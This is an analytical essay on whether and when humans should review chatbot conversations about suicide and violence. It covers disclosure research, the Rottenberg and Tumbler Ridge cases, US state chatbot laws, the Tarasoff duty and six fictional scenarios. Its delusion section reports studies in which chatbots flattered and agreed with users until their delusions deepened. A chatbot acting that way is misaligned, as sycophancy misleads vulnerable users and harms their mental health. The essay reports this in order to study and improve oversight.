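This supports the idea that knowing about a human reader makes people more guarded, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for a chatbot today. The volunteers came from Craigslist and were not selected for being suicidal. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the 239 people they recruited, many because they gave the wrong answer afterwards about who controlled the interviewer. And a human watching live is much closer to pre-approval than to a 1% chance that somebody reads the chat next month.

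What people admit about suicide can also depend on whether they are telling an app or a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* cites a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so some may have felt better by then, but such a large share suggests that many found it harder to tell a person.

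By contrast, Lee (2021), in *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*, found that people who kept a journal with a chatbot confided in it just as deeply after it introduced a mental health professional and brought that person into the conversations. But the participants knew who was reading and why, and nothing suggests that they expected the professional to send the police.

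Sona's results also count against the strongest form of the objection. The app warned participants that a clinician might contact them, but about a quarter of those in its second phase still set off an alert. Most of these people never answered the clinicians. Perhaps they were willing to tell the app about suicidal thoughts and were deterred only when a stranger contacted them to discuss those thoughts.

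People who want to avoid reviewers can easily switch to a chatbot without them. One reader of the website Speaking of Suicide commented that they would switch to a private service or run a model on their own computer if ChatGPT began notifying others. Open models have generally handled suicidal users worse than the leading commercial ones, so a person who switched could get worse answers as well as no human review.

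### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, told ChatGPT things she told almost nobody else. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, quotes the conversations in a 2025 New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*. Rottenberg prompted ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry. According to WKBW, the prompt also told it to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals.

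In early November 2024 Rottenberg wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, but that she did not want to because of what it would do to her family. ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone. She replied at one point that she was seeing a therapist but was not being truthful with her. She also wrote that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and did not intend to. In December she told her parents that she was suicidal, but described it as a passing crisis and reassured them. She died in early February 2025.

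Reiley argues for escalation because a human therapist who heard a plan with a date would have had to act. In Hepburn, *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, an interview for the podcast CrisisTalk, she distinguishes such a plan from a general wish to be dead, which many depressed people express. Rottenberg lived for about three months after that message, so even a reviewer who took a week to read it would have had time to call someone. Her parents could have learned of the danger a month before she told them, and knowing about the earlier plan might have left them less reassured in December.

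But she might never have written the message if she had expected anyone to read it. She had already kept these thoughts from a therapist who could have acted on them. Reiley acknowledged this difficulty to Hepburn, saying that many people use chatbots because a chatbot "does not have the power to rat them out", and that she does not know the answer.

The central disagreement is over what Rottenberg would have done without a private chatbot. Reiley told NPR that more of her daughter's distress would probably have spilled over into her relationships with her friend, therapist or parents. In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), the social worker Stacey Freedenthal replies that people hid suicidal thoughts long before AI, as she did at 25. She predicts that far fewer suicidal people will confide in ChatGPT if it starts notifying others, and thinks a well-behaved chatbot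 is better than being entirely alone with such thoughts.

One death cannot settle this, but a simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let *d* be the share of people in danger whom oversight silences, and *r* the share of the others whom a human reaches. Let *B* be the average benefit of being reached, and *L* the average loss from not confiding in the chatbot. Oversight does more good than harm if:

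(1 − *d*) × *r* × *B* > *d* × *L*

If detectors and reviewers identify 90% of the people who still confide, and clinicians reach 42% of those, as Sona's did, then *r* is about 0.38. If reaching someone does as much good as silencing someone does harm, the good and harm balance when oversight silences 27% of people in danger. If reaching someone does ten times as much good, they balance at 79%. If Reiley is right that people without a private outlet would turn to friends and family, *L* could be negative, and oversight would help some of the people it silences. The model leaves out the harm from false alarms, and nobody has good estimates of *d*, *B* or *L*.

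Some help would not require the chatbot to report the user. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, said that ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. It could also have helped her work out what to say. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University suggested that a trained human might join the chat and ask what is going on. A stranger would then read the conversation, but the user could answer or leave, and nobody in her life would have to know.

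### When people can agree to be read

Companies usually ask for consent at sign-up, when it means least. Few people read the terms, and someone who opens an account to get help with a spreadsheet isn't thinking about a future suicidal crisis. Even a warning that people remember may not prepare them, since some Sona participants were still surprised.

A useful notice would say who may read a chat, what leads them to read it and what they can do next, because people hold back when they are unsure about this. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was studying in another state and did not know its reporting laws, so hesitated to be honest with a university counselor. Some clinicians in *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* therefore tell clients early that suicidal thoughts alone do not necessarily lead to a hospital stay.

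If a company explains the threshold for review, people can stop just short of it. One patient in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts during pregnancy and after birth, told her therapist about her suicidal thoughts but not about her intent to act on them, because she feared being hospitalized. Similarly, if a chatbot company announces that only explicit plans go to a reviewer, users may disclose fewer plans. Explaining the threshold would still be fairer than leaving users to guess, and the conversations would still contain earlier signs.

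Telling people at the moment of review lets them choose what to write next. OpenAI says that under Trusted Contact, which alerts a person the user has named in advance, reviewers see a conversation only after ChatGPT has told the user that it may notify the contact. That promise covers only this feature, not the contractors who rate replies. Users can't take back what they have already written, and a frightened person may close the chat just when the reviewer needs to know more.

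Choosing a contact in advance is the clearest form of consent, because people do it while they can think calmly and they decide who will know. But people who are determined to hide can avoid it. Wilcox pointed out to NPR that a user can open a different account with no contact. Rottenberg, who told her chatbot to keep everything private, might never have named a contact.

### Ways to lower the cost

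Redaction removes names, addresses and similar details before anyone reads the chat. It suits reviewers who are judging the chatbot's replies, since they rarely need to know who the user is. But in live escalation, somebody eventually has to know whom to call. A company could show the reviewer a redacted chat and reveal the user's identity only after the reviewer decides to act, but this adds a step in an emergency. Redaction also can't protect a user whose story is identifying even without a name, such as someone who mentions being the only midwife on a small island.

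A summary exposes less of the conversation than a transcript. The reviewer might read that a user mentioned a plan, a date and a reason for staying alive, without seeing what the user said about a marriage. But the reviewer depends on the model that wrote the summary. OpenAI's safety summaries scored lower for accuracy than for relevance in OpenAI's own tests. A summary could also leave out a sarcastic remark that would have shown that the alert was false. Reviewers should be able to open the transcript when the summary is unclear, provided the company records each time they do.

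Automated analysis can go further and show staff only patterns across many users. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts features such as the topic from each conversation.
2. Software groups conversations with similar meanings.
3. A model describes each group and leaves out private details.
4. Analysts see the descriptions of groups that are large enough, and not the conversations.

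Such a system could show that many users are asking a chatbot whether it is conscious, or that conversations about dieting often turn to self-hatred. It reviews conversations afterwards and cannot help a particular person, because analysts do not know who is in a group. Linking the group back to accounts would remove the privacy protection. The minimum group size also hides rare failures. If a dangerous reply occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a million conversations contain about ten examples, which may be too few for the system to show.

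Reviewers can avoid reading anyone's chats against their will by reading only those of volunteers, as the auditors of the mental health chatbot Ash did. But the users who most fear being read are likely to refuse, so the sample may leave out many of those who hide the most.

Short retention limits what a hacker, a court or a curious employee can find, but it also limits how much harm the company can repair. Suppose a dangerous reply reaches 100 people a week and reviewers discover it after ten weeks. If the company deletes chats after 30 days, it can trace only about 430 of the 1,000 recipients. Families may lose evidence too. Rottenberg's best friend found her conversations five months after her death. If the service had deleted every copy by then, her parents would have had no explanation. A company could keep flagged conversations longer and delete the rest quickly, but it would then lose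 the cases its detector missed, which are the ones it most needs to study.

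## What the law requires before, during and after a conversation

In the United States, most of the law on chatbots and people in crisis comes from the states. Their statutes usually require the software to take a step such as showing a helpline number, and rarely require a human to read the conversation. Once a human has read a threat, older law that courts developed for therapists becomes relevant.

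### Before: approval by a licensed professional

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, sets a pre-approval rule. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy to the public, and they may not let AI generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations without their "review and approval". The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

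The approval rule doesn't cover therapeutic chats because the act bans them. A licensed professional may not let AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication", which includes offering reassurance or empathy to a distressed client. A therapist who read and approved every AI reply before sending it could argue that she, not the AI, was communicating with the client, but the act does not mention this arrangement.

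Professionals also may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states", although live escalation depends on such detection. If a therapist in Chicago gave her clients a chatbot that warned her when one of them sounded suicidal, the act, read literally, would forbid both the chat and the warning. Legislators were presumably thinking of software that diagnoses people, but they made no exception for safety alerts.

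The act exempts peer support, religious counseling, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can probably rely on the self-help exemption. If so, Illinois is strictest about chatbots that clinicians use, and the approval rule does not protect people who write to a general assistant.

Under the California State Assembly's *AB 1988* (2026), a bill, if a user stated an intent to harm themselves or others more than once within 72 hours, the company offering the chatbot would have to suspend the account until a human had reviewed it. The chatbot could send nothing more until a moderator had read the statement in context and recorded what to do, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The bill had reached the state Senate by May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

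This rule would guarantee that a human looked at the conversation. But it would also stop the chatbot from replying just after someone had said twice that they wanted to die, so the rule's safety would depend on how quickly the moderator responded.

### During: detect and refer

States have regulated the conversation itself mainly through laws on companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect such thoughts, followed by a referral. Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026.

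| Law | Duty when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Enforcement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Detect them and refer the user to a crisis service | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | November 5, 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Refer the user to a crisis service | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | January 1, 2026 |
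| Oregon's SB 1546 | Interrupt the conversation and refer the user | Private lawsuits, $1,000 per violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Follow a published protocol, which must also cover eating disorders | Private lawsuits | January 1, 2027 |

Neither California's SB 243 nor New York's law requires a human to read the conversation. A company can meet the referral duty by displaying a phone number, the weakest kind of handoff, and need not find out whether the person called. Oregon's stricter law requires companies to interrupt the conversation in real time, a duty the law firm Spencer Fane calls the most demanding safety provision of the three West Coast laws. But an interruption by software doesn't bring in a human either.

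It is also unclear which chatbots these laws cover. California defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations, but excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT could fall within that definition, since many people confide in it and it can remember earlier chats. New York's law covers systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalized conversations, as Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. A company could more easily argue that this definition excludes a general assistant.

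More laws followed in 2026. California enacted SB 1119, a children's safety law, in September. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) describes annual risk assessments and independent audits, though the audit reports are confidential. Nebraska's Conversational AI Safety Act takes effect in July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Tennessee has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

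### After: counting the referrals

From July 1, 2027, SB 243 requires operators to send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe how the operator detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. It may not include personal information, and the office will publish the data. Washington and Oregon instead require operators to publish their reports on their own websites, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

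The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users in danger and each report 1,000 referrals, each for a different person. The first company referred 900 people in danger and 100 who were fine, while the second referred 300 in danger and 700 who were fine. The second company missed 700 people in danger and the first missed 100, yet both report the same count. The count also includes repeat notices, so one person who sees a banner 20 times adds 20 to the total.

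SB 243 does not require operators to read past conversations, measure how many cases their detectors miss or report how long people wait for a human. A useful report would include the share of cases the detector catches on an independent test, the number of people referred and, where the company uses human reviewers, how long people wait for one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems the act classifies as high-risk. General assistants and companion apps are not on its list of high-risk uses. A chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression could still qualify if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. Software that ranks emergency calls or emergency patients by urgency is on the list, so a crisis service might be using a high-risk system even if the chatbot that referred someone there is not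 high-risk.

Where Article 14 applies, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The requirements call for a human on the loop, who doesn't have to approve each reply. Only reading transcripts a week later would probably not meet them.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. For an ordinary chatbot, the act mainly requires that users know they are talking to a machine.

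### The trouble with "evidence-based" detection

SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", without defining the phrase. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson, who writes for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, argues that such rules demand more than the evidence can support. The objection has three parts:

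1. Outside clinical settings, no widely validated method can accurately predict at scale who will attempt suicide.
2. Language models handle explicit statements well but often miss passive ones. In one test, a model treated a remark about wondering about death as philosophy and offered no crisis resources.
3. To detect risk, a company has to infer a user's mental health from private messages, and privacy laws in states such as Washington restrict the use of inferred health data.

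The weakest objection to SB 243 is about prediction, because the law concerns suicidal thoughts rather than future attempts. Published tests provide some evidence that detectors can recognize explicit statements of such thoughts. The objection about passive statements is stronger, because indirect hints were also the hardest to detect in the tests described earlier.

The phrase is also ambiguous because it appears in the section on annual reports and refers to "measuring" suicidal thoughts. It may govern how a company counts cases, how its live detector works, or both. Regulators could make the duty workable by requiring each company to test its detector on conversations the company did not write, and to publish separate results for explicit statements and indirect hints. Companies would then know what to measure, and the law would not imply that detectors can foresee a suicide attempt.

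The conflict between safety and privacy would remain. Hanson suggests human review of cases that models may miss, and clearer legal protection for companies that have to balance the two. More human review would expose more conversations to strangers, so the protection would need to limit how reviewers may use what they read.

### The Tarasoff principle

None of these detection rules specifies what a company must do after an employee reads a threat. The best-known legal answer for therapists comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

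In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the man. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

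The court held that if a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else.

This was an exception to the American rule that a person usually has no duty to protect a stranger from somebody else's violence. The argument for applying it to a chatbot company is that the company has a special relationship with the user, could foresee the violence and could identify the victim. All three are hard to establish in the Tumbler Ridge case.

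### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

Police say an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home on February 10, 2026. They say she then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had first flagged her ChatGPT conversations in June 2025, about eight months earlier.

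The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) sets out what the plaintiffs say happened next. They allege that:

- an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning"
- an internal safety team reviewed it and recommended sending the chat logs to the police
- company leaders vetoed the recommendation that June and deactivated the account
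- the user then registered a new one.

Victims and their families filed seven cases in April 2026. Teachers, students and a principal filed more on September 2, and the province of British Columbia sued on September 21. The September 2 complaints allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision about the police, and that the company put its reputation first. British Columbia alleges, based on what whistleblowers told The Wall Street Journal, that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team.

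OpenAI denies that Lehane took part in the original decision or that its investigators report to him. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, also called it "completely untrue" that the people who make these decisions do not prioritize safety. But Altman has apologized to the community for not reporting the account. The parties still dispute who decided, why, and whether the law required a different decision.

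British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without it, outsiders can't judge how serious the conversations looked in June 2025.

### Does the therapist's duty carry over?

**Special relationship.** A therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, is trained to assess danger and may be able to start the process of having the patient hospitalized. A chatbot company has contracts with hundreds of millions of users, most of them unknown to its employees. It can close a user's account, but that gives it little control over the person, as the Tumbler Ridge allegations illustrate. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that a website owed no duty of care to a user who died after buying drugs from someone he met there.

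But unlike a service that only connects users, a chatbot company answers them with its own product, often warmly enough that they confide in it, and employs people to assess threats. The California Supreme Court has also extended special relationships beyond medicine. In 2018 it held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class, partly because students depend on them. A court could reason similarly about a company whose reviewer has opened a particular user's file, even if it refused to impose a duty toward every user.

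The plaintiffs may not need to show a special relationship. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the province accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product. A lawyer for the September 2 plaintiffs claims that ChatGPT helped plan the attack. If it did, OpenAI would have helped create the danger, and the rule about strangers would protect it much less.

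**Foreseeability.** An automated flag alone is weak evidence that violence is coming, since novelists, gamers and frightened people all write about shootings. A reviewer's recommendation to call the police is much stronger evidence. If the safety team made one, OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody there could foresee violence. The recommendation would still not prove that an attack was likely. A team might recommend 100 referrals and be right about one, and a court that saw only that one would overestimate how clear the danger had been.

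Therapists can also check their judgment against professional standards, but chatbot reviewers have no equivalent, so each company largely decides for itself what a competent reviewer should notice.

The premise that there is an **identifiable victim** may be the weakest. A young offender in California had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood. The county released him without warning local families, and he killed a child. In 1980 the California Supreme Court found that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. Under a later California statute, therapists can be liable for failing to protect others only if a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person.

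The flag the plaintiffs describe does not identify a target. If the unpublished chats mention the school, its staff and students would be a fairly small, identifiable group. If the chats mention only a wish to shoot people, the California rule would favor OpenAI. Courts in some other states have been more willing to protect foreseeable victims even when a patient has not named them. The judges will also have to decide how far California law applies to deaths in Canada.

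The case for a duty therefore depends most on what the chats contained and on whether ChatGPT contributed to the plan. A reviewer who knew that a user planned to attack a particular school would be in a similar position to the Berkeley psychologist. But the plaintiffs must also show that a call to the police would have prevented the deaths, and when the psychologist called the police, they let the patient go.

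### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI's stated policy has become firmer since the account was flagged. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may" alert law enforcement to imminent threats of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published two months after the shooting, commits the company to notifying law enforcement whenever conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

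The 2026 criteria allow a referral even if the user has not explicitly mentioned a target, means or time. OpenAI has therefore committed to reporting some threats for which a California therapist probably could not be liable. It also says it tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts. Its reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, and experts in mental health and behavior help with difficult cases.

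OpenAI said in a post on October 30, 2026, that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is about 15 a week, or one for every 50 million weekly users if ChatGPT still had the 800 million it reported in late 2025. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no breakdown by country or outcome and no figure for any earlier quarter. The total could reflect careful selection, many missed threats or both.

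OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases as evidence that the referrals disrupt violent plots. In one, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

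Counting back 54 days puts the arrest around June 20, so the referral must have come before the quarter that the figure covers. The example is also less clear-cut than OpenAI suggests. The referral might have saved a child, but a court would need ChatGPT's replies to judge whether the man was planning a crime, inventing a story or following the chatbot's suggestions. A company that sends messages to the police should include enough of the conversation to show their context.

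In the October post, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user fixates on violence, and that it might pause the user's account if this kept happening. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the post does not include the number of chats OpenAI has ended or accounts it has banned.

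### Why self-harm is different

OpenAI's August 2025 post took the opposite approach to people who might harm themselves. The company said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because ChatGPT conversations are "uniquely private".

That still seems to be the policy for adults. OpenAI's April 2026 post mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. For people in distress, it describes crisis resources, alerts to parents and the planned Trusted Contact feature. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the 2025 statement, but it has not clearly repeated it either.

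Minors are an exception, at least in OpenAI's stated policy. In September 2025 Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities. OpenAI has not published how often this happens.

California courts have made a similar distinction for therapists. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to a patient who was a danger only to herself, so her psychiatrist had no duty to warn her parents. The court worried that a duty to disclose would damage the confidence that treatment depends on. A therapist must still treat a suicidal patient with reasonable care, which can include steps to prevent suicide. A chatbot company that copied only the confidentiality rule would omit this duty of care.

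Treating threats to others differently from suicide risk is a reasonable starting point. A potential murder victim has no say in whether the user's conversation stays private, and a suicidal person may stop confiding if doing so could bring the police. The distinction works less well for someone who might harm both themselves and others, so reviewers shouldn't dismiss a threat of violence because the conversation is also about suicide.

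SB 243 and New York's AI companion law require a response to suicidal thoughts but not to threats against other people. An earlier New York proposal would have covered possible physical harm to others (BillTrack50, 2025), but the adopted law omits that duty. Neither law would have required a call about the Tumbler Ridge account, even if both had applied to ChatGPT in June 2025.

### Could liability discourage companies from looking?

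A company that reads more conversations learns about more threats, and each one it fails to act on can become evidence against it. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on OpenAI's flag and on what its reviewers allegedly recommended, and the Raine complaint relies on the company's counts of flagged messages. A competitor that never scanned its chats would have no such record, and its lawyers might advise it not to start scanning.

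Early internet cases suggested that a company could increase its liability by reviewing content. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe, which did not review what users posted, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter. Four years later another court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects websites that remove objectionable material in good faith. It is doubtful that Section 230 protects a chatbot's own replies, since the company's system writes them.

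A company may still be liable for dangers it did not know about. The *Tarasoff* duty also covers dangers that a therapist should have recognized, and a claim about unsafe design does not depend on what a reviewer knew about one user. Laws on companion chatbots in states such as New York require companies to look for suicidal thoughts. Companies' incentive not to look is therefore strongest for threats to others, which these laws do not require them to look for.

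OpenAI's behavior so far does not suggest that lawsuits lead companies to monitor conversations less. It tightened its referral policy and announced new safeguards while the cases were under way. But OpenAI is famous and under intense scrutiny. A company with a small companion app might decide that collecting as little data as possible is safest for its business, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

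Liability could also push companies to report too much. If a company can be sued for staying silent but not for calling the police unnecessarily, its cheapest policy is to report every doubtful case. Needless reports would then harm people who write angry fiction or describe intrusive thoughts.

American law on child sexual abuse material offers a partial model. Federal law requires companies to report apparent abuse material once they know about it and limits their liability for reporting, but does not require them to search for such material. OpenAI searches anyway, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. The model is only partial because software can match a known image far more reliably than a reviewer can judge whether someone means a threat.

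For threats of violence, a law could protect companies from liability if they scan conversations, follow a published standard for referrals and record the reasons for each decision. It should not protect a company that ignores its own reviewers without good reason or sends the police a misleading selection of messages. SB 243 provides no such protection, because its duties add to those under other laws. A company that shows every required helpline number can still be sued over a threat that its staff read and did nothing about.

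## The same hard cases under each timing

The timings are easiest to compare on the same cases, so this section takes six fictional people through all three. Each person uses a chatbot whose company has the user's contact details and employs trained reviewers.

### An explicit disclosure at 3 a.m.

At 3:00 on a Tuesday morning, a student tells a chatbot that she intends to kill herself before it gets light.

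Under pre-approval, a reviewer reads the student's message when its turn comes in the queue. With one reviewer on duty who is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 4.5 minutes. The student is expecting an answer, so the reviewer can write to her without having to find her first, and can keep her company while she calls a crisis line, unless she has already closed the window.

Under live escalation, the chatbot answers at once. If software checks every message, a reviewer could learn about her within minutes and phone her. If it checks only finished transcripts and she keeps typing until 4:00, no human knows about her for an hour.

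Under post-hoc review, a human might read the conversation the next day. If the user is still alive and in danger, the reviewer can switch to live escalation and contact her. Otherwise, the reviewer can only learn how the chatbot answered.

### A delusion that grows over weeks

A retired engineer asks a chatbot about an odd pattern in his electricity bills. Over five weeks he comes to believe somebody is sending him coded warnings. The chatbot calls each discovery fascinating, and neither mentions harm.

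Real cases can look much like this. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labeled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 80% of the chatbot's messages showed signs of sycophancy, such as flattery or excessive agreement, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Only 69 user messages, or about one in 5,700 of all messages, were confirmed expressions of suicidal thoughts, so a suicide detector would have had very little to flag.

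A reviewer who approves the chatbot's replies to the engineer one at a time would probably pass nearly all of them. Checking facts would not be enough either, because a chatbot can mislead him with accurate facts about electricity meters if it mentions only those that fit his theory. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports simulations in which a flattering chatbot limited to true statements still led some simulated users into delusions, though fewer than one that could make things up.

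Some evidence supports scoring replies separately. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports that the average score for single exchanges closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. But software can calculate that average only after many exchanges, and separate scores don't show how earlier messages change the meaning of later ones.

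Software that counts warning signs over time seems more promising. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) analyzed 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations and found that a reply with one warning sign was more likely than average to contain others, and that the next reply often repeated the same sign. One sign is weak evidence of psychological harm, but a long run of them could justify an alert in the engineer's second week. A reviewer who then read his earlier chats could still help him before the belief took over his life.

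*DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, found that recent chatbots still behave in ways typical of such spirals, so better models have not removed the need for human oversight.

### An indirect question after a loss

A man whose wife died in the spring asks for help with a letter offering his dog to a neighbor. Earlier in the chat he asked for meal ideas for someone who is never hungry and mentioned that he is awake most nights. He may be planning suicide, or he may be grieving and about to move into an apartment that doesn't allow dogs.

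*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to hints like these. Three mental health support workers in London helped design nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The user mentions all five in the 21st message in one version and spreads them over the 21 messages in the other. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond to each scenario.

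| Model | Met the support workers' standard, signs together | Met it, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The researchers tested the models without the safety software and memory that companies add to their products, so the products may do better. They also judged only the reply to the last message, so a model got no credit for responding to an earlier sign.

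The two support workers expected almost the same response whether the signs came together or spread out. This suggests that people who read a whole conversation can connect the signs, but these two had helped choose them and knew what to look for. Under pre-approval, a reviewer who saw only the request for a letter would release the draft. One who read the whole chat might add a question about how the man has been coping since his wife died, which would do no harm if he is only moving house.

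A live detector might well not raise an alert. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which one model, DeepSeek-R1, responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. Post-hoc review would find the conversation only if software selected it or a random sample included it, and the man may have given away the dog by then.

### A joke that sounds like danger

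After a double shift, a paramedic tells a chatbot that the schedule will finish him off and that he has started choosing songs for his funeral. He is exhausted but not suicidal.

Live escalation could make things worse for him. If a detector flags the joke as serious and a reviewer agrees, a stranger's call wakes him up, or his sister gets a worrying notice. He may then stop telling the chatbot anything serious. A pre-approval reviewer would probably recognize the joke, so he would lose only a few minutes. Post-hoc review can't undo the call, but if reviewers find many similar mistakes, the company can adjust the detector, as Grow Therapy did when its software was too sensitive to panic-like symptoms.

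But the company can't just teach its detector to ignore jokes. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) points out that people often express suicidal thoughts through sarcasm and metaphor. Scult and colleagues describe a sensible intermediate step. When Grow Therapy's system detects a lower level of concern, it checks on the client's safety and offers resources. If the company's chatbot did the same, the paramedic could answer that he just needs some sleep.

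His answer would not prove that he is safe. *Two-Stage Voting* cites research in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. Still, a question in the chat gives him a chance to say more, and if he was joking, answering takes him only a few seconds.

### Diet advice from a friendly chatbot

A woman recovering from an eating disorder asks a chatbot to suggest lighter lunches before a wedding. Her request would worry only someone who knew her history. The chatbot cheerfully sends a plan and offers to help her stick to it, and this reply could harm her.

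Many live detectors would miss it because they look for danger in what the user writes. The one in the mental health chatbot Ash, for example, has no access to the chatbot's replies. In one test, Stamatis and colleagues sent ten prompts about eating disorders to Ash and six general models, 100 times each. An automated judge found potentially harmful content in 8.4% of Ash's replies and in 18% to 58% of the general models' replies. Those models are now at least a year old, and the researchers again tested them without the safeguards of a finished product.

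Pre-approval suits this case well if the reviewer knows about the eating disorder. Otherwise, the reviewer may mistake the plan for ordinary healthy eating. Post-hoc review comes after she has read the advice, but a correction the next day could still spare her weeks of following it. The company can also search for other users who received similar plans.

### Someone who thought nobody was listening

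A police officer tells a chatbot that he has been thinking about suicide. He has told nobody else because he fears losing his job.

If the app had said that a human reads every message before the chatbot answers, he would have written nothing. Pre-approval would have taken away his only outlet without giving anybody a chance to help. With live escalation, he might describe his exhaustion but leave out the suicidal thoughts that could lead to a call. He would probably say the most under post-hoc review that he didn't know about. A reviewer could then contact him, but doing so would reveal that he never had the privacy he had relied on.

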